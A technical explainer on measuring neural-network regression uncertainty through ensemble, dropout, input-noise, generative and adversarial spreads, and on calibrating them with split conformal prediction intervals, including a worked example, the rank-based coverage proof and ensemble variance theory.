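# Ensemble, dropout, input-noise, generative and adversarial variance as measures of neural-network uncertainty, and their conformal prediction intervals

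## Five ways to put a number on a network's uncertainty

A neural network trained for regression takes an input, such as the structure of a molecule or a medical scan, and predicts a number. The prediction alone doesn't show how far off it may be, so machine-learning researchers attach a second number, meant to be large where the prediction is likely to be wrong. One common family of methods disturbs the network's weights, its active units, its input or the random noise it starts from, and measures how much the prediction changes. These measures need little computation and are easy to add to an existing model, but their size has no fixed relation to the size of the network's errors. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, establishes that relation by rescaling the measures on labelled examples from outside the training data.

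In drug discovery, chemists describe a molecule's potency against a protein by its IC50, the concentration that halves a biological response. They usually report it on a logarithmic scale, pIC50, where 7 means 100 nanomolar and each additional unit means a tenfold gain in potency. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Reliable Prediction Errors for Deep Neural Networks Using Test-Time Dropout*, trained networks to predict pIC50 from a molecule's structure, using 24 data sets from the public database ChEMBL, each for a different protein. The typical (root mean square) error on test molecules was between 0.55 and 0.80 units, a factor of roughly four to six in concentration.

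Suppose such a network predicts 7.0 for a new molecule and the laboratory then measures 6.4. The 7.0 is the point prediction, f(x), where x is the molecule. The residual is the true value minus the point prediction, here −0.6, and its absolute value, 0.6, is the error. An uncertainty scalar, u(x), is one positive number per input that should be large where the error is likely to be large. A prediction interval is a range, say 6.0 to 8.0, that should contain the true value with a probability the user chooses in advance. A chemist can act on an interval directly. For example, in a retrospective screening exercise, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender counted a molecule as a hit only if the lower end of its interval was above the potency they wanted.

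### The five scalars

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, list five scalars that come from disturbing a model.

The first measure is the spread of predictions across an ensemble. A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. If five of them predict 6.7, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.3 for our molecule, the mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation, which we use as u(x), is 0.2.

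Dropout gives a similar spread from a single network. It began as a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step to discourage overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the prediction, so that each pass runs through a slightly different network. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender used 100 repeats per molecule.

Measuring uncertainty through small random changes to the input requires no special preparation of the network. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, flipped and rotated a low-resolution image, ran each version through a trained super-resolution model, reversed the flip or rotation on the output and computed the variance of the outputs at each pixel. They also added Gaussian noise, either right after the input or at deeper layers.

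A generative model takes random noise along with the input and returns a different plausible output for each draw, so the spread of its outputs can serve as u(x). *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) also draws repeated samples, but measures the distance from the true value to the nearest sample instead of the samples' spread.

The last scalar uses an adversarial perturbation instead of a random one. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, within a budget ε, in a direction computed to move the output as much as possible; u(x) is the size of the resulting change in the output. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, stepped each input back and forth along the sign of the gradient of the network's loss and measured how the outputs varied. Their task was binary classification, so their measure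 is related to the regression scalar but is not an instance of it.

| Scalar | What changes between predictions | What the user needs | Settings that alter its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | trained weights | several separately trained networks | number of networks, how the training runs differ |
| Dropout spread | active units | one network, usually trained with dropout | dropout rate, which layers have dropout |
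| Input-noise spread | the input | one finished network | noise level, choice of transformations |
| Generative spread | noise fed to the generator | a generative model that accepts the input | how the model is fitted and sampled |
| Adversarial change | the input, along a gradient | a network with accessible gradients | budget ε |

All five methods perturb something and measure how far the prediction moves, without using the true value of the new case. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe scalars that are learned from true values, such as a second model's prediction of the size of the first model's error, or a variance that a network outputs alongside its mean. A perturbation scalar is not fitted to true values unless the user tunes its settings against labelled data.

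### Why a spread of 0.2 does not mean errors of 0.2

Treating the ensemble's 0.2 as the standard deviation of a normal distribution gives a 95% interval of 7.0 plus or minus 1.96 times 0.2, or 6.6 to 7.4, which misses the measured value of 6.4. Networks with the same design and training data can make similar errors, so they can agree closely even when they are all wrong. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, describe this naive way of building an interval. They doubt its probabilistic interpretation because practical ensembles are ad hoc and only roughly approximate the Bayesian calculation that would justify it.

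The dropout rate alone can set the size of the spread. In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) trained a single linear layer with 500 weights on two sets of 3,200 numbers centred on 10, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. Their theory predicts a variance of 0.05 for both sets at a dropout rate of 0.2, and 0.20 for both at a rate of 0.5. The experiment gave 0.058 and 0.076 at the lower rate, and 0.214 and 0.249 at the higher. Raising the dropout rate more than tripled the measured variance, while the tenfold difference in the data's standard deviation had little effect on it.

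Intervals of plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, computed from those variances, would be labelled 95% intervals but would contain far fewer of the values. In the quieter set, they would contain about a third of the values at the lower dropout rate and a little over 60% at the higher rate. In the noisier set, they would contain fewer than one in ten at either rate.

A fair defense of dropout is that its variance was never supposed to include the scatter of the data. The literature separates two sources of uncertainty, which *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) calls data and model uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is the spread in the true value that remains even for a perfect model with the same inputs. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it.

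Potency measurements contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) searched ChEMBL for molecules tested in more than one assay (laboratory test) against the same protein. Of the paired IC50 values, 64% differed by more than 0.3 log units and 27% by more than one log unit, a factor of ten. Strictly matching the recorded assay conditions and applying other filters reduced these figures to 48% and 13%, but discarded almost 99% of the data. A network that receives only the molecule's structure has no information about which assay produced the value, so for that network the scatter is aleatoric. Adding the assay conditions to the input makes part of the scatter predictable, so the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model receives.

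Separating them does not calibrate the dropout spread. *NOMU* (2021) treats the noise in the data as a separate, known term, but still needs to multiply the dropout spread by a free factor, c, before the result can serve as an error bound. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) rates dropout as less well calibrated than ensembles, largely because its results depend so heavily on the dropout rate. The input-based scalars have the same weakness. Mi and colleagues tried noise levels and dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.5, and Alarab and Prakoonwit tune the largest ε.

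A generative model may produce samples that are close together but far from the true answer. *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (2023), which studies models that generate images from noise, treats the difference between future samples and the current one as a separate question from their distance to the true image. In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also start from the lack of calibrated uncertainty in generative models.

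An uncalibrated scalar u(x) can still be useful, because it may be larger for the molecules on which the network does worse.

### Coverage, width and the interval to beat

Coverage is the share of cases whose true value falls inside the interval. Marginal coverage is measured over all new cases. Conditional coverage is measured among cases with a given input or in a given group, and it is much harder to achieve. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which 90% of people are in group A and 10% are in group B, so intervals that always contain the true value for A and always miss it for B have 90% marginal coverage. They note that, in full generality, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input.

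A method can also achieve high coverage by reporting very wide intervals, so Dewolf and colleagues judge methods by average interval width too. Among intervals with the right coverage, narrower ones are more informative.

Conformal prediction sets the interval's width using a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. The simplest version, the constant-width interval, finds the error q that about 90% of the calibration cases do not exceed and reports f(x) plus or minus q for every new case. The scaled interval is f(x) plus or minus q times u(x), where q is now taken from the conformal scores, which are the errors divided by u(x). Both intervals have the promised marginal coverage if the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. The overall scale of u(x) does not affect the scaled interval, because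 doubling every u(x) halves q, but it still matters a great deal whether u(x) is larger for inputs with larger errors.

*Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a simulated data set whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true values scatter normally around a known curve, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in the left half and 0.8 in the right. If the point prediction is the exact curve, a short calculation gives a constant-width 90% interval of about plus or minus 1.03, which covers practically every case on the left but only 80% on the right. If u(x) equalled the true standard deviation, the interval would be plus or minus 0.20 on the left and 1.32 on the right, with 90% coverage in each half and an average width about a quarter smaller. A scalar that varies without regard to the errors loses this advantage and can easily do worse than the constant-width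 interval, which is the baseline to beat because it needs no extra computation.

The main alternative to these measures is quantile regression, which trains a model to predict chosen percentiles of the target, such as the 5th and 95th, instead of its mean. These percentiles directly give both ends of an interval. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible because a standard deviation or similar scalar isn't necessarily related to the percentiles needed for an interval. They also report that quantile regression usually works better in practice.

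### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof holds for every network and data distribution that meets its assumptions, which is more general than any experiment can be. But the proof of marginal coverage holds even when u(x) is useless as a measure of uncertainty, so it gives no reason to choose one scalar over another. Proofs about the scalars tend to concern very small models. Verdoja and Kyrki could derive their formulas only for the single linear layer and relied on experiments for anything larger.

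*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) simulates data by choosing the mean and variance of the target as functions of the input and then drawing samples, so it can compare conditional coverage with a known truth. Real data rarely allow this comparison because most inputs have only one measured value. However, the simulated noise may look nothing like the noise in a real assay.

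Benchmarks on real data sets can measure marginal coverage, coverage within groups and average width for several methods under the same test. Dewolf and colleagues compared Bayesian, ensemble, direct interval and conformal methods and found that performance varied widely between data sets, which is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on only two or three. A benchmark that splits one data set at random also makes exchangeability hold by design.

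Conditions in deployment can differ from those in training. Gawlikowski and colleagues count this difference, known as distribution shift, among the main sources of error in neural networks. The ordinary coverage guarantee no longer holds once new cases differ from the calibration cases. Tests on changed data measure how much coverage is lost, but their results apply only to the change tested. A scalar that widens the intervals for unfamiliar molecules might not widen them for a new assay.

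Applied studies can show whether the intervals are narrow enough to use, and they reveal difficulties that don't appear in benchmark results. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) wanted an interval for the radiation dose at every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a head-and-neck cancer patient. Exchangeability is plausible between patients but not between the voxels of one body, so they calibrated on one score per patient. Intervals required to hold at all voxels simultaneously reached the target coverage but were very wide.

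## The proof that conformal intervals reach their coverage

If a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its conformal score is equally likely to have any rank among their scores, which is why a conformal interval reaches its target coverage.

### The recipe

The procedure outlined earlier is split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. For a scaled interval it has four steps:

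1. Train the network and decide exactly how to compute u(x). Change neither afterwards.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score s = |y − f(x)| / u(x).
3. Choose a miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new input x, report f(x) plus or minus q times u(x). If k is larger than n, q is infinite and the interval contains every number.

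Angelopoulos and Bates describe the score as a correction factor because multiplying it by u(x) gives the actual error.

Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, introduced both the split method for regression and the idea of dividing the error by an estimate of its size. Earlier conformal methods repeated all their computations for every new case, which is impractical for a model that is slow to train. Papadopoulos and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, and fitted a second model to the logarithm of its error. They then divided the error by e raised to the second model's prediction. On simulated data about queues in banks, where the target ran from 0 to 0.7, this scaling cut the median width of the 95% intervals from 0.39 to 0.28. The gain was smaller on Boston house prices, where the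 95% and 99% intervals were narrower in all three configurations but the median 90% interval was slightly wider in two.

*Normalized nonconformity measures for regression conformal prediction* (Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) applied the idea to nearest-neighbour regression. "Nonconformity measure" is the older name for a conformal score, and "normalized" means divided by a quantity like u(x). *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2011) tested six such scores, with u(x) based on an input's distance from its nearest training examples, on how much the labels of those examples disagree, or on both. A perturbation scalar replaces u(x) in the same procedure.

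### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set has only nine cases, and the user accepts a miss rate of 0.2.

| Case | Error | u(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.8 |

Here k is 10 times 0.8, or 8. In order, the scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, so q is the eighth smallest, 1.8. A new case with u(x) = 0.5 gets an interval of plus or minus 0.9, and one with u(x) = 2 gets plus or minus 3.6. The constant-width interval uses the errors themselves, so every new case gets plus or minus 2.8, the eighth smallest error. Averaged over the nine inputs, the half-width is 1.74 with scaling and 2.8 without.

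If u(x) were the standard deviation of a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.28 would give the half-width of an 80% interval. The multiplier computed from the calibration cases is 1.8, so intervals based on the normal distribution needed to be about 40% wider.

The overall scale of u(x) cancels out, so multiplying every u(x) by ten lowers q to 0.18 and leaves every interval unchanged. For the same reason, the intervals are the same whether the standard deviation of a five-network ensemble is computed by dividing by five or by four. Calibration also sets the free factor c needed in *NOMU* to turn a dropout spread into an error bound.

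Squaring u(x) changes the intervals. This mistake is easy to make because many descriptions of these scalars, including the list by Angelopoulos and Bates, refer to variances. If the user divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, q becomes 2.0. The half-width falls to 0.5 at u(x) = 0.5 and rises to 8 at u(x) = 2, and the average over the nine inputs is 2.62, almost as wide as the constant-width interval. Both versions guarantee the same marginal coverage, but the standard deviation is the more natural choice because it has the same units as the error.

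At a miss rate of 0.05, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99.

### The rank argument

Let s_new be the score of the new case, which the user can't compute because the true value is unknown. The interval contains the true value exactly when the error is at most q times u(x), that is, when s_new is at most q. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens when s_new is among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores.

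Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Exchangeability makes s_new equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α. In the worked example it is 8/10, which equals the 80% target.

Rounding k up adds less than one, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can push coverage above that limit but never below the target. Adding vanishingly small random noise to the scores removes the ties, as Angelopoulos and Bates note.

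The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case. Without it, a user with ten calibration cases would take the ninth-smallest score for a 90% interval and get coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The correct choice is the tenth, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues prove the result by treating the data as drawn in two stages, first an unordered collection of n + 1 cases and then a random order for them. The probability depends only on the second stage. They also hold the training set fixed, so they can treat f(x) and u(x) as arbitrary functions.

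The proof does not require u(x) to be larger where the errors are larger. Suppose that, in the worked example, cases 1 and 2 had u(x) = 2 and cases 8 and 9 had u(x) = 0.5, so that u(x) was largest where the network did best. Then q would be 5.6 and the average half-width would be 5.4, nearly twice that of the constant-width interval. The coverage guarantee would still be 80%. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman give a more extreme case, in which the score is the same for every example and the resulting region is the whole number line, which is valid but uninformative.

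### What the proof requires

The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, as they are when all are drawn independently from one distribution. They are not exchangeable if the calibration molecules all come from one chemical series and the new molecule comes from another.

The network must not have learned from the calibration cases. If it had memorised them, their errors would all be zero, q would be zero and every interval would shrink to a point. A milder form of this problem is easier to miss in an ensemble whose members each train on a different random resample of the data. The cases that one member leaves out can't serve as the calibration set for the recipe above, because other members have trained on them.

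Anything the user tunes, such as the dropout rate, the noise level, the adversarial budget ε or the moment to stop training, must also be chosen without the calibration cases. In *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Regression Neural Networks* (2023, first published in 2011), Papadopoulos and Haralambous trained ten networks from different starting weights and kept the one that did best on a validation set taken from the training examples, not the calibration set. A user who computes all five scalars on the calibration cases and keeps whichever gives the narrowest intervals breaks this rule. The coverage guarantee holds for each scalar if it is chosen beforehand, but not for one selected this way.

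The calculation of u(x) must not use y, the true value for x. It can use labels from the training set, as Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman did to measure how much an input's neighbours disagree. Adversarial perturbations usually follow the gradient of the network's loss, which depends on y and so can't be computed for a new case. In regression, the user can follow the gradient of the output f(x) instead. If u did depend on y, the set of all values with a low enough score would still have the promised coverage, but it would no longer be f(x) plus or minus q times a known number.

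Dropout, input noise and generative sampling add randomness. The proof allows this if the user draws the random numbers by the same rule for both calibration and new cases. Suppose a user calibrates 90% intervals with 100 dropout passes per case but runs only ten on new cases to save time. If the errors and the dropout predictions are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the calibration set is very large, a short calculation shows that coverage falls to about 87%, because a standard deviation from ten passes is less stable than one from a hundred.

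Coverage in the same model falls further, to roughly 80%, if the user calibrates with ten passes but then repeats the ten passes five times for each new case and keeps the smallest spread. Applying the same rule to the calibration cases would restore the guarantee but make q larger.

### How coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. For a particular calibration set, q is fixed, and the intervals may contain somewhat more or less than 90% of future cases.

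If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the long-run coverage follows exactly a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. This holds because the proportions of all possible scores that lie below each calibration score are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the long-run coverage is the k-th smallest of these n proportions. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, find that 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target typically give a coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. They consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

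With 99 cases and the same target, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 percentage points. In the worked example, with nine cases and an 80% target, it is 12 points, and about one calibration set in five would give a long-run coverage below 70%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

Holding back cases for calibration also leaves fewer for training. When Papadopoulos and Haralambous held back 99 of the roughly 455 training examples in the Boston house-price data, the network's root mean square error rose from $4,060 to $4,310. On a data set of 4,177 shellfish, holding back 299 cases raised the error only from 2.091 to 2.099. Their calibration sets always had one case fewer than a multiple of 100, so that (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels and rounding adds nothing to the coverage.

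The theory limits coverage from above as well as below, so a measured coverage that is too high is also a warning sign. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues reported that their constant-width 90% intervals contained between 93.6% and 97.7% of the house prices, depending on the configuration, averaged over 100 random splits with 99 calibration and 25 test cases each. The expected figure is 90%, and the standard deviation of the average is about 0.7 percentage points, according to a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for such repeated tests. An excess this large suggests a departure from the conformal procedure or an error in the table, although the 2002 paper presents the results as confirmation that the method is valid. On the same data, Papadopoulos and Haralambous later measured a miss rate of 10.2% at the 90% level, close to the 10% that the theory predicts.

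### Scalars close to zero

A perturbation scalar can be very small or zero. The members of an ensemble may agree, or the network's output may be so flat around an input that added noise doesn't change it. Dividing by such a scalar produces an enormous score.

If case 4 in the worked example had u(x) = 0.01 instead of 0.2, its score would be 40 instead of 2.0. The 80% intervals wouldn't change, because case 4 already had the largest score and q is the eighth smallest. But for 90% intervals k is 9, so q would rise from 2.0 to 40, and a new case with u(x) = 2 would get an interval of plus or minus 80 instead of 4. A new case with u(x) = 0.01 has the opposite problem. With q at 1.8, its interval is plus or minus 0.018, and it's hard to believe that the network is ever that accurate.

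Fortuna, a software library that implements the recipe, stops with an error message if any u(x) is zero or negative, but it doesn't check for tiny positive values or for calibration sets that are too small. With nine cases and α = 0.05, it would compute a quantile at level 10/9, which is above the maximum of 1, so the user has to check the size of the set separately.

A common remedy is to add a constant β and divide the error by u(x) + β. With β = 0.5 and the tiny scalar for case 4, the 90% multiplier in the example is 1.44, and the interval for a new case with u(x) = 2 is the prediction plus or minus 3.6. β must suit the units of u(x), and a very large β makes the denominators nearly equal, so the intervals again have nearly constant width.

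Papadopoulos and Haralambous had this problem. They predicted the size of the error with a second, linear network and tried β = 0 and β = 0.5 on four data sets. For the house prices, which span 45 units, β = 0.5 gave the narrowest intervals. The average width of the 99% intervals, leaving out the narrowest and widest tenth, was 38.7 for constant-width intervals, 39.9 with β = 0 and 34.9 with β = 0.5. In the bank data the target spans only 0.48, and the constant 0.5 removed nearly all the benefit of scaling. The median width of the 90% intervals was 0.059 without scaling, 0.038 with β = 0 and 0.058 with β = 0.5.

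Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman set the constant in a better way, by dividing their distance measure by its median over the training examples before adding 0.5. A typical input then has a scaled distance of 1 whatever the units, so 0.5 is half the typical value. The same scaling works for an ensemble or dropout spread, provided the median comes from training inputs and not from the calibration set.

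They also tried dividing the error by e raised to the power γ times the scalar, where γ is a positive setting. This denominator is never below 1, so dividing by it can't inflate the scores, and it grows quickly for inputs unusually far from the training data. On the shellfish data the two remedies performed almost alike. The median width of the 95% intervals was 9.5 without scaling, 8.3 with the added constant and 8.2 with the exponential. The 2002 method also divides by a power of e, but its exponent is a predicted logarithm of the error, which can be strongly negative, so the denominator is always positive but can be close to zero.

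The exponential is even more sensitive to the units of u(x) than the added constant is. In the worked example with γ = 1, the 80% half-widths are 0.8 at u(x) = 0.5 and 3.6 at u(x) = 2, quite close to those of the plain recipe. If every u(x) is ten times larger, the half-widths become 0.5 and about 1.6 million.

The best setting may also depend on the miss rate. In the plain recipe, moving from 80% to 90% intervals multiplies every width by the same factor, but errors may have longer tails on difficult inputs than on easy ones. Bellotti (2020), in *Constructing normalized nonconformity measures based on maximizing predictive efficiency*, optimised the parameters of such scores directly for narrow intervals and found that the best values typically differ between confidence levels.

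### Two other ways to correct a raw interval

The user can also start from a raw interval and move both ends outward by the same amount, q, instead of scaling u(x). Angelopoulos and Bates describe this method for quantile regression, where the raw interval runs between two predicted percentiles. The score is how far the true value falls outside the raw interval, and it is negative if the value falls inside. The rank argument applies unchanged, and a negative q makes the intervals narrower.

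The method suits quantile regression because the raw interval already has roughly the right width, which a perturbation scalar does not provide. If the raw interval in the worked example is f(x) ± u(x), the scores are the errors minus u(x), the eighth smallest score, q, is 0.8, and the half-widths are 1.3 at u(x) = 0.5 and 2.8 at u(x) = 2. If every u(x) were a tenth as large, q would be 2.6 and these half-widths would be 2.65 and 2.8, which are nearly equal. Dropout and ensemble spreads are often much too small, so adding a constant can obscure any information they hold. If every u(x) were ten times larger, q would be −4.5, and an input like case 4 would get an empty interval.

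The table compares the rules on the nine calibration cases at the 80% level. Each pair gives the half-width at u(x) = 0.5 and at u(x) = 2.

| Rule | Half-widths | Average over the nine inputs | Half-widths if every u(x) is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 2.8 and 2.8 | 2.80 | 2.8 and 2.8 |
| Divide by u | 0.9 and 3.6 | 1.74 | 0.9 and 3.6 |
| Divide by u squared | 0.5 and 8.0 | 2.62 | 0.5 and 8.0 |
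| Divide by u + 0.5 | 1.1 and 2.8 | 1.64 | 0.9 and 3.3 |
| Divide by e to the power u | 0.8 and 3.6 | 1.58 | 0.5 and 1.6 million |
| Add a constant to f ± u | 1.3 and 2.8 | 1.77 | 0.5 and 15.5 |

The nine invented cases show that changing the units of u(x) leaves the intervals unchanged only under the constant-width rule and the rules that divide by a pure power of u(x). Nine invented cases are not enough to determine which rule gives the narrowest intervals in general.

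The other construction keeps all the dropout predictions instead of reducing them to a standard deviation. An uncorrected 80% interval would run from their 10th to their 90th percentile. Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*, calibrate the nominal level by computing intervals at many levels, measuring the coverage of each on the calibration set, and using the level that reaches the target. In the rank argument, the score of a case is the lowest nominal level whose interval contains the true value.

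If the dropout predictions were normal for every input, the percentile method would give the same intervals as dividing the errors by the predictions' standard deviation, because each nominal level would correspond to one multiplier. When the predictions are lopsided, the percentile interval can extend further on one side, whereas f(x) plus or minus q times u(x) is always symmetric.

But percentiles can't extend beyond the most extreme prediction. The five networks in the earlier potency example predicted between 6.7 and 7.3, and the laboratory measured 6.4. No percentile level would produce an interval that includes 6.4, but a large enough multiplier would.

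This limit matters because raw dropout intervals are often far too narrow. Nava and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each of five public data sets, used 562 for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. Raw dropout intervals with a nominal level of 80% contained between 45% and 68% of the true values on average. If the predictions and errors were normal, raising coverage from 45% to 80% would take a nominal level of about 99.4%. The ends of that interval usually lie outside the range of 100 dropout passes, so the method needs several hundred passes.

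After calibration, average coverage was between 77% and 81%. The variation between repetitions was also close to the standard deviation of 4 percentage points that the theory predicts for sets of this size. The constant-width intervals in the same experiment are harder to explain, because they covered 87% on the concrete-strength data and 85% on another set. The method should give 80%, and the average of 20 repetitions should differ from that by only about a point. These baseline intervals were therefore wider than necessary, which makes any comparison of widths too favourable to the dropout method.

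## What theory says ensemble and dropout variance measure

Conformal calibration sets the overall scale of u(x), but it can't change which inputs have larger values. An identity from 1994 shows which part of the error an ensemble's spread leaves out. The theory of dropout is more contested, because the size of the spread depends on the dropout rate, which users usually fix in advance.

### The error that all members share

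Suppose an ensemble has M members, which predict f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on up to f_M(x). The point prediction is their mean, and the variance v(x) is their average squared distance from that mean:

f(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x)

v(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − f(x))²

The uncertainty scalar u(x) is the square root of v(x). Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, connected the variance to the error with a simple formula:

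(y − f(x))² = (1/M) Σ (y − f_m(x))² − v(x)

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Let y be the target, f the mean prediction and f_m the prediction of member m. Each member's residual is then (y − f) + (f − f_m), and squaring it and averaging over the members gives the result. The cross-term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

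If three ensemble members predict 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 6 and their variance is 2.67. If the true value is 7, the members' squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67, and subtracting the variance leaves 1, the squared error of the mean. If the true value is 12, the squared errors are 64, 36 and 16, which average 38.67, and subtracting the variance leaves 36. The error of the mean is six times larger in the second case, but the variance is the same because its formula doesn't include the true value.

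Since a squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is always at least v(x). A large spread therefore means that the members are inaccurate on average, but as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, they can also be inaccurate when the spread is small. The conformal score uses the members' mean, however, and the bound doesn't apply to the mean's error. If the true value were 6, the mean would be exactly right despite the variance of 2.67.

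In a simple model, each member's prediction error is the sum of a shared error b(x) and a deviation that is independent across members and has variance w(x). The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then b(x)² + w(x)/M, plus the variance of any noise in y, while the expected value of v(x) is w(x)(M − 1)/M. Adding members makes v(x) a better estimate of w(x), but it also reduces how much the deviations contribute to the error of the mean. In a large ensemble, almost all the remaining error comes from the shared error and the noise, which v(x) does not measure.

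The spread is a useful scalar only if the members disagree more on inputs where their shared error, or the noise, is larger. Krogh and Vedelsby give one reason to expect this. Networks that fit the same training examples closely are accurate and in agreement near those examples, so large errors and large disagreements both have to occur further away. When they trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, the error and the disagreement followed each other quite closely but not perfectly. However, their target had no noise, and they warn that strongly biased networks agree even outside the training data.

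### How to build a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. For regression it has five steps:

1. Create M networks of the same design, five by default, each with different random starting weights.
2. Give each network two outputs, a mean μ_m(x) and a variance σ_m²(x), with a small minimum that keeps the variance positive.
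3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order. For each case, the loss is half the logarithm of σ_m², plus (y − μ_m)² divided by 2σ_m².
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. Move every feature of a training input by a small ε (1% of the feature's range by default) in the direction that increases the loss, keep the original label, and train on both versions.
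5. Average the means to get the point prediction, and combine the variances as described below.

The first term of the loss penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that variance. If a network gives the same output for a group of training cases, the loss is lowest when σ_m² equals their mean squared residual. Step 4 makes the predictions smoother around the training examples. This step is part of training and uses the true values, so it is separate from the adversarial scalar.

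Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and random ordering of the training data gave enough variety. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually benefit from more data.

This choice limits what the disagreement can measure. One definition of epistemic uncertainty is how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on different data. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives a version of this definition: N times the variance of the predictions obtained by retraining with each of the N training cases left out in turn. If the model is just the average of N measurements with variance σ², this gives approximately σ²/N, the squared standard error.

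A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and changes only the random part of training. For ordinary linear regression with more cases than weights, the spread would normally be zero, because every starting point leads to the same solution, even with very few cases. Neural networks have many solutions, so their spread is not zero. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from experiments that deep ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from random optimisation, and that this part appears to be the majority. The linear example shows that this part can't be the majority for every model.

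### Predicted noise and disagreement

The combined variance of a deep ensemble is the sum of two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − f(x))²

The first part is the average noise the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) identifies the first with aleatoric uncertainty and the second with epistemic uncertainty.

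In the potency example, the five predictions had a standard deviation of 0.2, so the disagreement has a variance of 0.04. If each network also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average noise variance is 0.36 and the total variance is 0.40, for a total standard deviation of 0.63. A second molecule with the same noise but twice the disagreement would have a total standard deviation of 0.72. Its conformal interval would be twice as wide as the first molecule's if scaled by disagreement alone, but only 14% wider if scaled by the total standard deviation.

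The two parts match their labels only if the networks can fit the data well. *Position* (2025) tested a deep ensemble on synthetic data with almost no noise, where the networks' predictions were systematically biased. The predicted noise was too high and the disagreement stayed low. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all the networks are off by 0.5 in some region, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is 0.01 + 0.25, or 0.26, and almost all of that comes from bias.

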